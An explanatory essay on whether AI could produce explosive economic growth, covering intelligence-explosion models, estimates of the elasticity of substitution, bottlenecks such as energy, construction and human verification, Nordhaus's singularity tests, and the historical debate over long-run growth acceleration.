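To estimate capability, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. That length has doubled every four to seven months. For efficiency, he relied on published estimates, which differ by a factor of ten. When he drew values at random from the uncertain ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the draws. It never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

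The 49 percent reflects little more than uncertainty, and Tadepalli says the more robust finding is that efficiency is the likely constraint. A return of 1.07 would also produce a very gradual explosion, because in his model each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the pace of progress by only about 5 percent. Software progress would accelerate rapidly only if the return were well above 1.

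His model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips that train new models and run experiments, and a shortage of those could stop an explosion that his conditions allow. The evidence behind this debate is thin. In a November 2025 essay listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions are shakier than most people realize and that more experiments would be the best way to improve the evidence.

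Another limit is that some research steps have to happen in sequence, however many researchers are available. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July report for Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements one round after another. The usual equations leave out this limit by assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already.

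Trammell adds a technology for working in parallel, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The pace of research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them in parallel. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual explosion in growth occurs. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate.

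AI research is hard to split up for two reasons. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips do not shorten a training run whose steps must follow in order. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems could be better than people at this because they can share notes and code instantly. But copies of one model tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks automated research will probably still produce an explosion, but that we can't tell from past data when, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit.

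Ord reaches a related conclusion by looking at how long each trip around the loop takes. If each generation of AI needs at least three months to build the next, there are at most four generations a year, and progress after any number of years is finite, even if every generation brings a larger improvement than the last. A singularity requires the time per generation to shrink toward zero. Ord expects that any period of ever-faster progress would probably end when that time could not shrink further. Progress could still be alarmingly fast under such a limit. Four generations in a year, each ten times better than the one before, would make AI 10,000 times better.

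### From AI progress to GDP

Software that improves itself does not raise GDP much until people use it to produce other things. Spending on AI research is a small part of the economy, so making that research free would save little. The larger effect comes from better AI automating tasks elsewhere, which has the same limits as any other partial automation.

Suppose an intelligence explosion made all cognitive work free within five years. At σ = 0.3, the one-time gain of 19 to 78 percent would add 3.5 to 12 percentage points to annual growth for those five years, which would be extraordinary by the standards of the past 150 years. But unless machines also took over physical work, growth would then depend on how fast people improved at tasks like cooking, nursing and repairing roofs. This is why Moll and Imas can expect an explosion in AI capabilities but not in GDP.

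In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones also expects weak links to slow any acceleration, even once machines can do every task that people can. If an AI designs a good household robot in an afternoon, the factory and then the robots still have to be built. In the Y = BK economy with B at 0.8, where growth is already 11 percent a year, the stock of machines takes almost seven years to double.

The production loop could also start without an intelligence explosion. If ordinary progress produced robots and software that did all work at a low enough cost, machines could build more machines even if AI research had become very slow. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed the theoretical literature and found that fully automating production is enough by itself to raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models. Automating research speeds up the change but may not cause it alone. GDP forecasters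 should therefore watch the cost of a robot that can do a warehouse worker's or an electrician's job at least as closely as the pace of AI research.

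## How easily the economy can work around scarce inputs

A cheap robot electrician would matter for growth because most of these models treat an electrician's work as hard to replace. If builders could use more software and less wiring, they wouldn't need the robot. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, and it strongly affects the forecasts. In the earlier calculation, free cognitive work raised output by 19 percent when σ was 0.3 and by 238 percent when it was 0.75. Even a low σ limits growth only while some tasks remain slow to improve, so critics of these models dispute the forecasts of what machines will be able to do as well as the value of σ.

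### How economists estimate σ

Economists look at how far firms shift toward machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. The effect of relative costs is hard to isolate because technology changes over the same years and also alters how many machines firms want.

Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, gives figures for American private industry that illustrate the problem. From 1987 to 2021, capital per unit of labor grew by 1.7 percent a year, while wages rose by 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of using capital. If the rise in relative wages caused the whole shift toward capital, σ is 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9, and machines and workers are substitutes. If σ is 0.5, the rise in relative wages explains only 0.45 points of the 1.7, and new technology has to explain the rest. Young's equations then imply that capital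 became less productive by about 0.9 percent a year, while labor became more productive by about 1.6 percent.

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez showed in 1978 that data on prices and quantities cannot distinguish between accounts like these, so every estimate of σ depends on an extra assumption about technology. Young assumes that the unpredictable yearly changes in the productivity of capital, labor and purchased inputs are unrelated to one another, and calls this assumption "heroic". Under this assumption, the models that best fit data on 61 industries have a σ between capital and labor of around one half. The task model predicts that capital productivity falls as automation spreads.

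Most other studies also find a σ below 1. According to Young, Gechert and colleagues surveyed 3,186 estimates and found that three quarters were below 1. They also found signs that researchers publish high estimates more readily than low ones. Young reports that the survey puts σ at about 0.5 after correcting for this, while Jones and Tonetti cite the same survey for a mean of 0.3. A survey of American studies gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87.

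### From capital and labor to tasks

AI forecasts depend on the σ between tasks, which is harder to estimate because no statistical agency records the price or quantity of a task. Jones and Tonetti therefore reason from estimates for capital and labor. When wages rise, firms buy more machines for the tasks that machines already do, and they hand some of their workers' tasks to machines. The σ between capital and labor reflects both responses, so the σ between tasks, which leaves out the second, must be lower. They chose 0.3 on this basis.

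The argument sets an upper limit on σ between tasks but no lower limit. If σ between capital and labor is 0.5, σ between tasks could be 0.4, which would make the gain from free cognitive work 31 percent, or 0.1, which would make it 5 percent.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 instead in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. They trace this value to a 2019 study by Humlum of three broad groups of occupations. They also note that some estimates are above 1, citing *Changes in Between-Group Inequality* (Burstein, Morales and Vogel, 2019), a study of how computers changed pay across occupations. *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (Jerbashian, 2024) also reports a value above 1, between workers and a combination of information technology and intellectual property such as software.

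| Source | What firms switch between | σ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Capital and labor | About 0.5 | 61 American industries, 1987–2021 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks | 0.3 | Chosen to be below the capital-labor estimates |
| Korinek and colleagues | Tasks | 0.5 | Humlum's estimate for occupation groups |
| Burstein and colleagues | Occupations | Above 1 | United States, 1984–2003 |
| Jerbashian | Labor and information capital | Above 1 | Nine European countries, 1996–2020 |

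The high values at the bottom of the table are compatible with the low ones at the top. A dishwashing machine is a nearly perfect substitute for a person washing dishes and a very poor substitute for a cook. Jerbashian's result mostly concerns machines replacing people within a task, as does Adachi's finding that robots replace production and transport workers more easily than other capital goods do. Task models already allow for such replacement. Occupations are a less clear case because they overlap. An office manager can take over some of an accountant's work, so σ between occupations should be higher than σ between tasks.

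None of these studies directly estimates σ between cognitive and physical work, which is the value that matters most if AI makes cognitive work abundant before robots become good. I would treat 0.3 to 0.5 as a working range and distrust any forecast that depends on the exact value within it.

### More time and bigger price changes

Firms can switch between inputs more easily when they have more time. If fuel becomes expensive, a delivery company keeps driving the vans it has and buys more efficient ones when they wear out. Cakir Melek and Orak (2023) found that the ease of switching between equipment and energy in the United States has changed over time. Once they allowed for this, they could explain most of the variation in energy's share of income from 1963 to 2019 by the quantities of inputs that firms used.

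Delays can also keep σ low permanently. In Fornino's (2021) model, robots would completely replace production workers in the long run if firms could install them without cost or knew their future sales. Because changing the number of robots is costly and sales are uncertain, firms keep some workers, whom they can hire for a busy period and then let go.

Estimates of σ mostly come from price changes of a few percent a year, and may not hold when a price falls a thousandfold. Barnett argued in 2025 that σ between remote and in-person work is far above 1, so a huge number of AI remote workers could raise output enormously. *Comment on Barnett 2025* replies that a σ measured today cannot show whether there would be a bottleneck once remote work is far more abundant.

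Suppose half of the economy's costs go to remote work, a quarter to in-person work that remote work could replace, such as sales visits, and a quarter to in-person work that it could not replace, such as surgery. When remote work gets slightly cheaper, firms use it to replace sales visits, so the measured σ between remote and in-person work is well above 1. A σ of 2 would imply that a hundredfold increase in remote work multiplies output by 30. But if σ between surgery and everything else is 0.5, and the number of surgeons stays the same, output can at most quadruple.

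A σ estimated in ordinary times may instead be too low. Firms have little reason to look for ways around a task that costs them almost nothing, but they might invent some if that task slowed everything else. Growiec and Mućk (2015) developed production functions in which σ changes as firms use more capital per worker, which would allow for either error.

Computing offers the best test of how the economy responds to a very large price change. Jones and Tonetti take the fall in computers' share of income since 2000, from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as a sign that σ is below 1. New uses for computers also affect that share, so we can't tell from it how far below 1 σ is.

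### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus made σ the central question in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His model economy uses a fixed amount of labor and a rapidly improving stock of "information capital." If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is below 1, growth slows, as it does when a fast-growing sector's share of the economy shrinks. If σ is above 1, information capital comes to dominate production and growth rises without limit. If σ is 1.25 and information capital improves 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

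Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and proposed six signs that one is coming. The results below are from a 2017 version of his paper. The last column gives the current assessment from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which kept only three of the signs.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
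|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous, since σ is close to 1 | Dropped, because estimates are hard to keep current |
| Faster productivity growth | No | Neutral |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes, but over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
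| Rapid productivity growth that official statistics miss | No | Dropped, for lack of regular data |

The Stanford lab follows 12 indicators. It rates six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The "strong" rating is less dramatic than it sounds. For each indicator, the lab estimates the range of values we would expect if the trend had stopped in 2010, and counts a value in the top 5 percent of that range as strong evidence. An old upward trend that merely continues will eventually reach that level. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing trends of this kind.

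One of the neutral indicators is more informative about a takeoff. The lab calculates what share of electronics spending pays for capital rather than labor, counting the whole supply chain. That share would be 100 percent if machines could build machines without people, but it is flat or falling slightly.

Nordhaus's dates deserve less weight than the yes-or-no results. The dates come from extending recent trends in a straight line, although the theory under test implies that the trends would speed up. A commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* also objects that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data. The first test relies on Nordhaus's model, in which a singularity requires σ above 1. In task models, growth can explode with σ well below 1 if machines eventually do every task, so a low σ doesn't rule out a singularity.

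### Whether AI can get around the bottlenecks

Coey complains that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI" and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. In an early draft, Jones and Tonetti found that output in 2040 would be only 4 percent higher than without the acceleration. Coey suggests several ways the model could understate the effect of AI.

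One suggestion is that firms would aim their research at bottleneck tasks. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve itself separately from the rest of technology. It has no digital workers, whose number would grow with investment and who could directly relieve the shortage of human labor.

Coey's most consequential suggestion is that AI could change how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. Jones and Tonetti set this effect, ϕ, at −2. If AI made old work much easier to search and combine, ϕ might rise to −1, and a 1 percent increase in research would eventually bring 0.5 percent more ideas instead of 0.33 percent. The feedback in their slower simulation is already 0.95, and the threshold for explosive growth is 1, so this change would probably push it over. Coey offers only anecdotal evidence that AI is having this effect.

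Bayesian Investor accepts the model but rejects its input values. The blogger expects robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer do the bottleneck tasks, and that the past pace of automation is a poor guide to its future pace because earlier machines could each do only one kind of job.

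Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 3 percent by 2030, as Bayesian Investor forecasts, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, roughly 15 times the historical pace. Bayesian Investor bases the forecast partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and claims that the trend carries over to physical tasks. That claim is the weakest step in the forecast, because METR measures work that people do on computers.

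Jones and Tonetti respond to the idea that firms will redesign production to avoid bottlenecks. They define tasks broadly, as things people have always had to do, such as tilling the soil. Farmers tilled by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Each redesign counts as a new way of doing the same task, so the historical rate of automation already includes it. Critics therefore have to argue that AI will make redesign faster than before, which is plausible. But the faster of the two simulations already includes some of that speedup, and machines in it still need about 40 years to take over the last tasks.

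Physical work could take longer to automate than office work, and the need for it limits research as well as production. Korinek and colleagues include that limit in their scenarios to 2030, so even in the most extreme one, AI's help with research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity. They think this is probably an underestimate because the model omits robots and some of the feedback from research to automation.

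*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out when people would keep such jobs permanently. If the world's computing power stops growing, a physical task can stay with people just because automating it takes too much computing. If computing power grows without limit, the paper finds that people keep the work only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, however much computing is used. That is a much stronger requirement, and many physical tasks are not essential. Bayesian Investor accepts that robots might never take over dementia care or professional sports, but does not think growth depends on either.

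Not all economists reject the critics' view. In 2026 slides for the Bank of England, Korinek lists self-replicating robots that make physical labor less valuable among the developments to expect soon. Until such robots exist, past automation is the best evidence we have about the speed of future automation, but it would be a poor guide to the years after a cheap, general-purpose robot went on sale.

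### Energy, land and chips

Even if machines could do all the work, they would still need energy, land and chips. Economists can use the formula for infinitely productive tasks to calculate how much a scarce input matters. If one input never increases or improves while everything else becomes unlimited, output rises to (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level, where s is the scarce input's share of costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between inputs.

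| Scarce input's share of costs | Maximum output at σ = 0.3 | Maximum output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 5.3 times today's | 50 times today's |
| 5 percent | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 10 percent | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 20 percent | 2.0 times | 5 times |

Even an input that makes up 2 percent of costs would eventually cap output. But the caps in the σ = 0.5 column would allow decades of very fast growth, and few inputs are truly fixed.

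Scarce energy should mostly delay growth, because machines can build power plants and people can use energy more efficiently. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, an early computer. Smelting metal and moving freight cannot improve nearly as much, because physics sets a minimum on the energy they need. Energy would cap output if its supply stopped growing. Nothing in the American data yet suggests unusual demand. The Stanford lab finds ordinary growth in energy use and a slight increase in the growth of electricity generation.

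People can't make much new land, but they can build upward and raise crop yields. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is 1, land would slow growth without stopping it from accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for acceleration requires that the inputs machines can multiply make up at least 68 percent of costs, so a 10 percent share for land would not prevent acceleration. If σ is below 1, growth would eventually fall toward the rate at which people learn to use land better.

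Factories can make more chips, so a shortage delays growth only until more are built. It limits growth in the long run only if total computing power levels off, as in the case where people keep the physical jobs that take too much computing to automate.

### How fast firms can add capital

In simple growth models, people can always build more machines. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is slow to adjust over a few years, so part of the gain from AI goes to the owners of existing machines and data centers as higher returns instead of to workers as higher wages. The shortage of machines also holds back output, but only until firms have built more.

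Buildings could be a more persistent problem. Lee (2026), in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, finds that as equipment has become cheaper in rich countries, buildings and other structures have become more expensive. About half of the rise in construction prices since 1996 comes from falling productivity in construction. Firms that buy cheap robots still need buildings to house them. As long as construction productivity doesn't improve, structures slow growth every year and make up a growing share of the cost of expanding. Robots that could build would remove much of this drag, so the solution depends on the same machines as the rest of physical automation.

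### Human checking of AI work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce input will be people's capacity to check AI's work. Computing keeps getting cheaper, but checking depends on human time and experience. They think this explains why the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds.

Suppose an AI agent does eight hours of human work in a few minutes, and a person needs an hour to check it. In an eight-hour day, that person can approve eight days' worth of work, and a faster agent would not raise that number. For any task that needs human checking, the time spent checking limits how much AI can increase output per person.

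Catalini and colleagues expect the cap to tighten. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over the junior jobs, there will be fewer experts later. Experts who write down what they know also help train the AI systems that replace them. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how much work needs this kind of checking, and the need varies widely between tasks. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but nobody can quickly confirm that a ten-year investment plan is sound.

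Firms can also skip the checking, and competition will give them a reason to. GDP could then grow quickly while part of the output was worthless or harmful, which Catalini and colleagues call a "Hollow Economy". In that case checking would limit the real benefit but not measured growth.

### Goods that people want from other people

Some customers will pay for a human teacher, nurse or musician even when a machine does the job as well. Catalini and colleagues expect many people to work in fields where customers value status and human connection. Automation can't relieve this bottleneck, because these customers want a person to do the work.

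If people want human services in fairly fixed proportion to everything else, the Baumol effect pulls measured growth toward the rate at which those services improve. If 10 percent of spending went to these services and their supply stayed fixed, the caps in the table would apply. Supply would probably grow, because people who lost other jobs could move into this work, and that would raise the caps without removing them.

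The limit applies to what households enjoy, and so to GDP. It would not stop machines from building more machines, data centers or weapons. An economy that mostly produced these things could grow explosively even if every family still wanted a human kindergarten teacher.

### Whether anyone will buy the output

Automation tends to move income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it. If total spending falls as a result, firms might have too few customers for what AI can produce.

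In an ordinary slump this only delays growth. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show that AI could depress spending in this way. They also show that a central bank could turn the slump into a boom by making borrowing cheaper, though in the short run it would face a harder choice between inflation and unemployment. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works through several models and concludes that the economy would shrink only under unrealistic assumptions, but that weak demand could push AI-driven growth toward the low end of current forecasts.

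The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization that serves central banks, simulates a longer-lasting version in which firms foresee a shrinking market for what AI produces and decide that automating the next task isn't worth the cost. Productivity then stalls even though the technology could automate more. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), an October BIS working paper, argues that large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes to investment, so the consumer market that rewards new AI products gets relatively smaller.

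Consumption can grow even as its share of output falls. If output grew by 10 percent a year for a decade while consumption fell from 70 to 50 percent of it, consumption would rise by 85 percent. Firms that build machines also buy AI, and in the economy where machines do all the work, a higher investment share makes growth faster. The BIS mechanism would cap productivity only if inventors earned their returns mainly from consumers and the consumer market grew too slowly to repay them. Governments could also weaken the mechanism by taxing capital income and giving the money to people who would spend it.

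## Past changes in the growth rate and what they show

The steady growth since 1870 is one growth regime, a long period with a single typical growth rate, and it replaced a much slower one. For most of history, people slowly got better at producing food and other goods, but the gains went into feeding larger populations, and the average person stayed about as poor as before. An economist in 1700 who extended that trend would have badly underestimated growth over the next two centuries. How the slower regime ended is the best historical evidence on whether the present one could end.

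### When population absorbed the gains

Thomas Malthus, an English economist, described the old regime in 1798, just as it was ending. Suppose a village has a fixed amount of land, and landowners receive a third of its output. Output per person is then A × (T/L)^(1/3), where A is technology, T is land and L is the number of people. A better plow that raises A by 10 percent makes everyone 10 percent richer at first. More children then survive, so the population grows and each person has less land to work. Income per person is back at its old level once the population has grown by a third (1.1³ is 1.33).

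*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates when productivity in England began to grow, using wages and population, which are among the best-recorded numbers for the period. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population, and real wages rose because each remaining worker had more land. Wages fell again as the population recovered, and by 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and wages as in 1300. If people had learned to produce more from the same land over those 330 years, the same number of workers would have earned more.

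From then on wages and population rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by about 2 percent per decade until 1800, and grew by about 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Even the last rate is only about half a percent a year, less than half the average for American private business since 1950.

Other estimates disagree. Gregory Clark's series shows English productivity no higher in the mid-1800s than in the 1400s, and Stephen Broadberry and colleagues found slow growth in income per person from 1270 on. But *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016), which used yearly GDP estimates instead of wages, put trend growth per person at zero before the 1660s, with two accelerations afterward. Both methods date the first growth to the 17th century, long before steam-powered factories.

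### How the old regime ended

In *Malthus to Solow* (2002), Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott proposed a simple account of how economies escaped stagnant living standards. In their model, people can produce goods using land, labor and capital, as on a farm, or using only labor and capital, as in a factory. At first the factory method is so unproductive that nobody uses it, and population growth keeps living standards flat.

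Economic growth can speed up sharply even if the pace of invention stays the same. Suppose a factory worker could produce only a quarter as much as a farm worker, and factory methods improved by 1 percent a year. Factories would become profitable after about 140 years and would add nothing to output until then. Workers would then begin to move from farms to factories, where output depends much less on land. Population growth would no longer hold down income per person as it had before, and incomes would start to rise.

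In the model, factory methods improve for generations while nobody uses them, which is hard to believe of real factories. Its treatment of land has better support. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land, because coal replaced energy from wood and animal feed.

### Britain as a test of damping

The Industrial Revolution shows what happens to total growth when a few industries suddenly improve very fast. Historians used to describe it as a takeoff of the whole British economy, but in the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley showed that total growth had been much slower than this description implied. The table uses estimates from Crafts's earlier work and from Crafts and Harley's *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992), with 1700 set to 100.

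| | 1700 | 1760 | 1861 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 100 | 147 | 1,423 |
| Agricultural output | 100 | 143 | 385 |
| Total output | 100 | 151 | 750 |
| Output per person | 100 | 120 | 198 |

Industrial output rose almost tenfold in the century after 1760, and cotton and iron grew faster still in their best decades. Output per person rose by only 65 percent, or half a percent a year. Total output grew by 1.0 percent a year from 1760 to 1801 and by 1.9 percent from 1801 to 1831, but the labor force grew by 0.8 and then 1.4 percent a year, so most of the growth in output came from extra workers.

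Total growth was held down during the Industrial Revolution for the same reasons it is in modern economies. Cotton was a small industry when it began to boom, so even rapid growth there added little to the total. Steam power spread slowly, and it raised productivity only after a delay and by less than electricity or computers later did.

*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* quotes Crafts's estimates of growth per person as 0.31 percent a year in 1700–1760 and 0.35 percent in 1780–1801. An economist in 1801 with perfect statistics would have seen almost no change in growth, even though Britain was entering the largest change in living standards in its history. Crafts has since revised the estimates using new evidence that more people already worked in industry in the mid-1700s than previously thought. The revised estimates show faster productivity growth in industry than the 1980s estimates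 did, but total growth remains largely as slow.

So damping delayed the effect for decades but did not prevent a change in the growth regime. The Baumol effect also did not stop industry's share of the economy from rising, as agriculture's share of British output fell from 37 percent in 1760 to 18 percent in 1861. Trade probably helped, since Britain sold much of its cotton cloth abroad, and foreign buyers kept spending on cloth long after British households had enough of it. A country that exports AI services could grow in the same way. But the world as a whole cannot export, so the British case is a weaker guide to global growth.

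### Whether growth has been speeding up for millennia

Some researchers doubt that the Industrial Revolution was a break from the earlier trend. They think growth has been accelerating since prehistory and that the steady growth since 1870 is the exception.

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave this idea its standard form. In its model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use every invention, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Under Malthus's rule, better technology supports more people. These assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates that go back a million years. The last column below divides the growth rate by population, so it would be constant if the prediction held exactly.

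| Year | World population, millions | Growth over the following period, percent a year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The growth rate rises by a factor of about 450 from 10,000 BC to 1960, while the last column stays within a factor of four. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the regions with more land, and so more potential inventors, had more advanced technology. The Old World was first, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The chance of getting that order at random is 1 in 24. But four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in other ways, such as which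 plants and animals people could domesticate.

A quantity whose growth rate rises with its size reaches infinity at a definite date. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues illustrated this in 1960 by fitting such a curve to world population and jokingly predicting that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, because people who get rich enough choose to have fewer children. Kremer's more general model allows for this effect of income.

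Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that growth has jumped between steady rates instead of accelerating smoothly. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) accounts for two million years of world output with three modes of growth.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
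| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 |

Each growth mode is 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next jump were similar, output would double every one to two weeks. Hanson admitted that this sounds fantastic, but noted that industrial growth would have sounded just as fantastic to farmers. In his later blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he still expects such a jump within a century or so, with a doubling time of a month or less.

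Hanson's fit for the industrial row has overestimated recent growth. It makes the switch from farming to industry very gradual, with a midpoint in 2020, when world growth should have been halfway between the two rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. But world output took the 19 years up to 2019 to double, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year. An alternative fit with a 15-year doubling time was also too fast. Because the model overestimates growth in the current mode, it is a poor basis for predicting the next one to the nearest week.

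The most careful statistical work is David Roodman's. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, fits a model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. It estimates an exponent of about 0.55, so each doubling of world output raises its growth rate by about 46 percent on average. An exponent of zero would give ordinary exponential growth. In 10,000 simulations starting from 2019, the median run reached infinite output in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the estimated chance that output never explodes was effectively zero. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) reports the same median year.

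Roodman does not believe output can become infinite, because the time inventions take to spread is enough to rule it out. When he let growth use up natural resources, the simulated explosion ended in collapse. He takes this result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look.

Roodman also tested his model by fitting it only to data before a given date and forecasting the next figure. If the model were right, actual output would be spread evenly across the range of forecasts. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, so the model underestimated the Industrial Revolution. All four figures since 1990 were low in the forecast range. To get from output of $74 trillion in 2019 to the $500 trillion that his fitted curve reaches in 2037, the world would have to grow by about 11 percent a year, three times its recent pace. AI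 Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has been far below the long-run trend.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, has the best explanation for why a model that fit the past so well has failed since about the 1960s. His *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) points out that for most of the last 10,000 years, extra output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke once families in rich countries began to have fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that, in theories where ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates while extra output leads to more people and stops accelerating once population growth no longer depends on output.

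### The dispute over ancient data

All of these fits depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) concludes that these numbers give almost no support to a long acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted population data up to 1700, the exponent that Roodman puts at 0.55 came out somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero.

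An error in one early population estimate could make a slowdown look like an acceleration. In Kremer's table, population growth rose from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.061 percent a year between AD 1 and 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, growth fell from 0.042 to 0.034 percent a year. Errors of that size are quite possible because only a few empires counted their people at the time.

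Garfinkel favors the view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-time transition. It happened in and around Britain, while China made little technological progress despite having perhaps thirty times as many people. On Kremer's account, China's larger population should have given it the advantage. Farming societies were also limited by their dependence on plants for food, fuel and animal power, until coal removed that limit. Most economic historians Garfinkel had read took a similar view.

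In a reply, Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He argued that throwing out the figures for AD 1 to 1500 removes some evidence for steady acceleration, but also one of the main pieces of evidence against it, because growth in those centuries was slower than the accelerating model predicts. From 1500 on, where the data are better, growth clearly sped up. Christiano also objected that a model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that growth between 1500 and 1900 would look much the same during a single transition lasting a few centuries.

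Roodman added that Garfinkel had often tested whether the exponent equals 1, as in Kremer's theory, though any value above zero is enough for explosive growth. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the historical record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, which seems fair.

The outcome of this debate matters less to AI forecasts than its length suggests, because on either account the growth rate has risen enormously at least once. But the ancient data cannot support a specific date. Roodman's projection of 2047 depends on one relationship having held from the first farms to the present, and his own tests show that it did not hold well in the 19th century or since 1990.

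### How fast an economy can reorganize

The fastest sustained growth on record comes from countries that were catching up with richer ones. Japan from the mid-1950s to 1973, South Korea for about three decades from the 1960s, and China for three decades after 1978 all grew about 10 percent a year. At that rate output rises 17-fold in 30 years, whereas American income per person took 144 years to rise that much.

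These cases are evidence against the idea that people can't change their working lives that fast. China moved hundreds of millions of workers out of farming within a generation, and built the cities, power plants and roads they needed. Governments, schools and banks adapted well enough for growth to continue. Slow adoption, as with electric motors in American factories, is therefore partly a choice. Firms replace old equipment slowly when the gain is small, and these countries had far more to gain.

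Countries such as Japan and South Korea could grow so fast because they could use technology that other countries had already developed. A Korean shipbuilder in 1975 could buy a proven design and sell the ship to an existing world market. Underemployed farm workers were ready to fill the new jobs. As these advantages ran out, growth slowed, and Japan's rate roughly halved after 1973. Being able to borrow technology is not enough by itself. Garfinkel notes that South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of their history, although both could have copied the same foreign machines.

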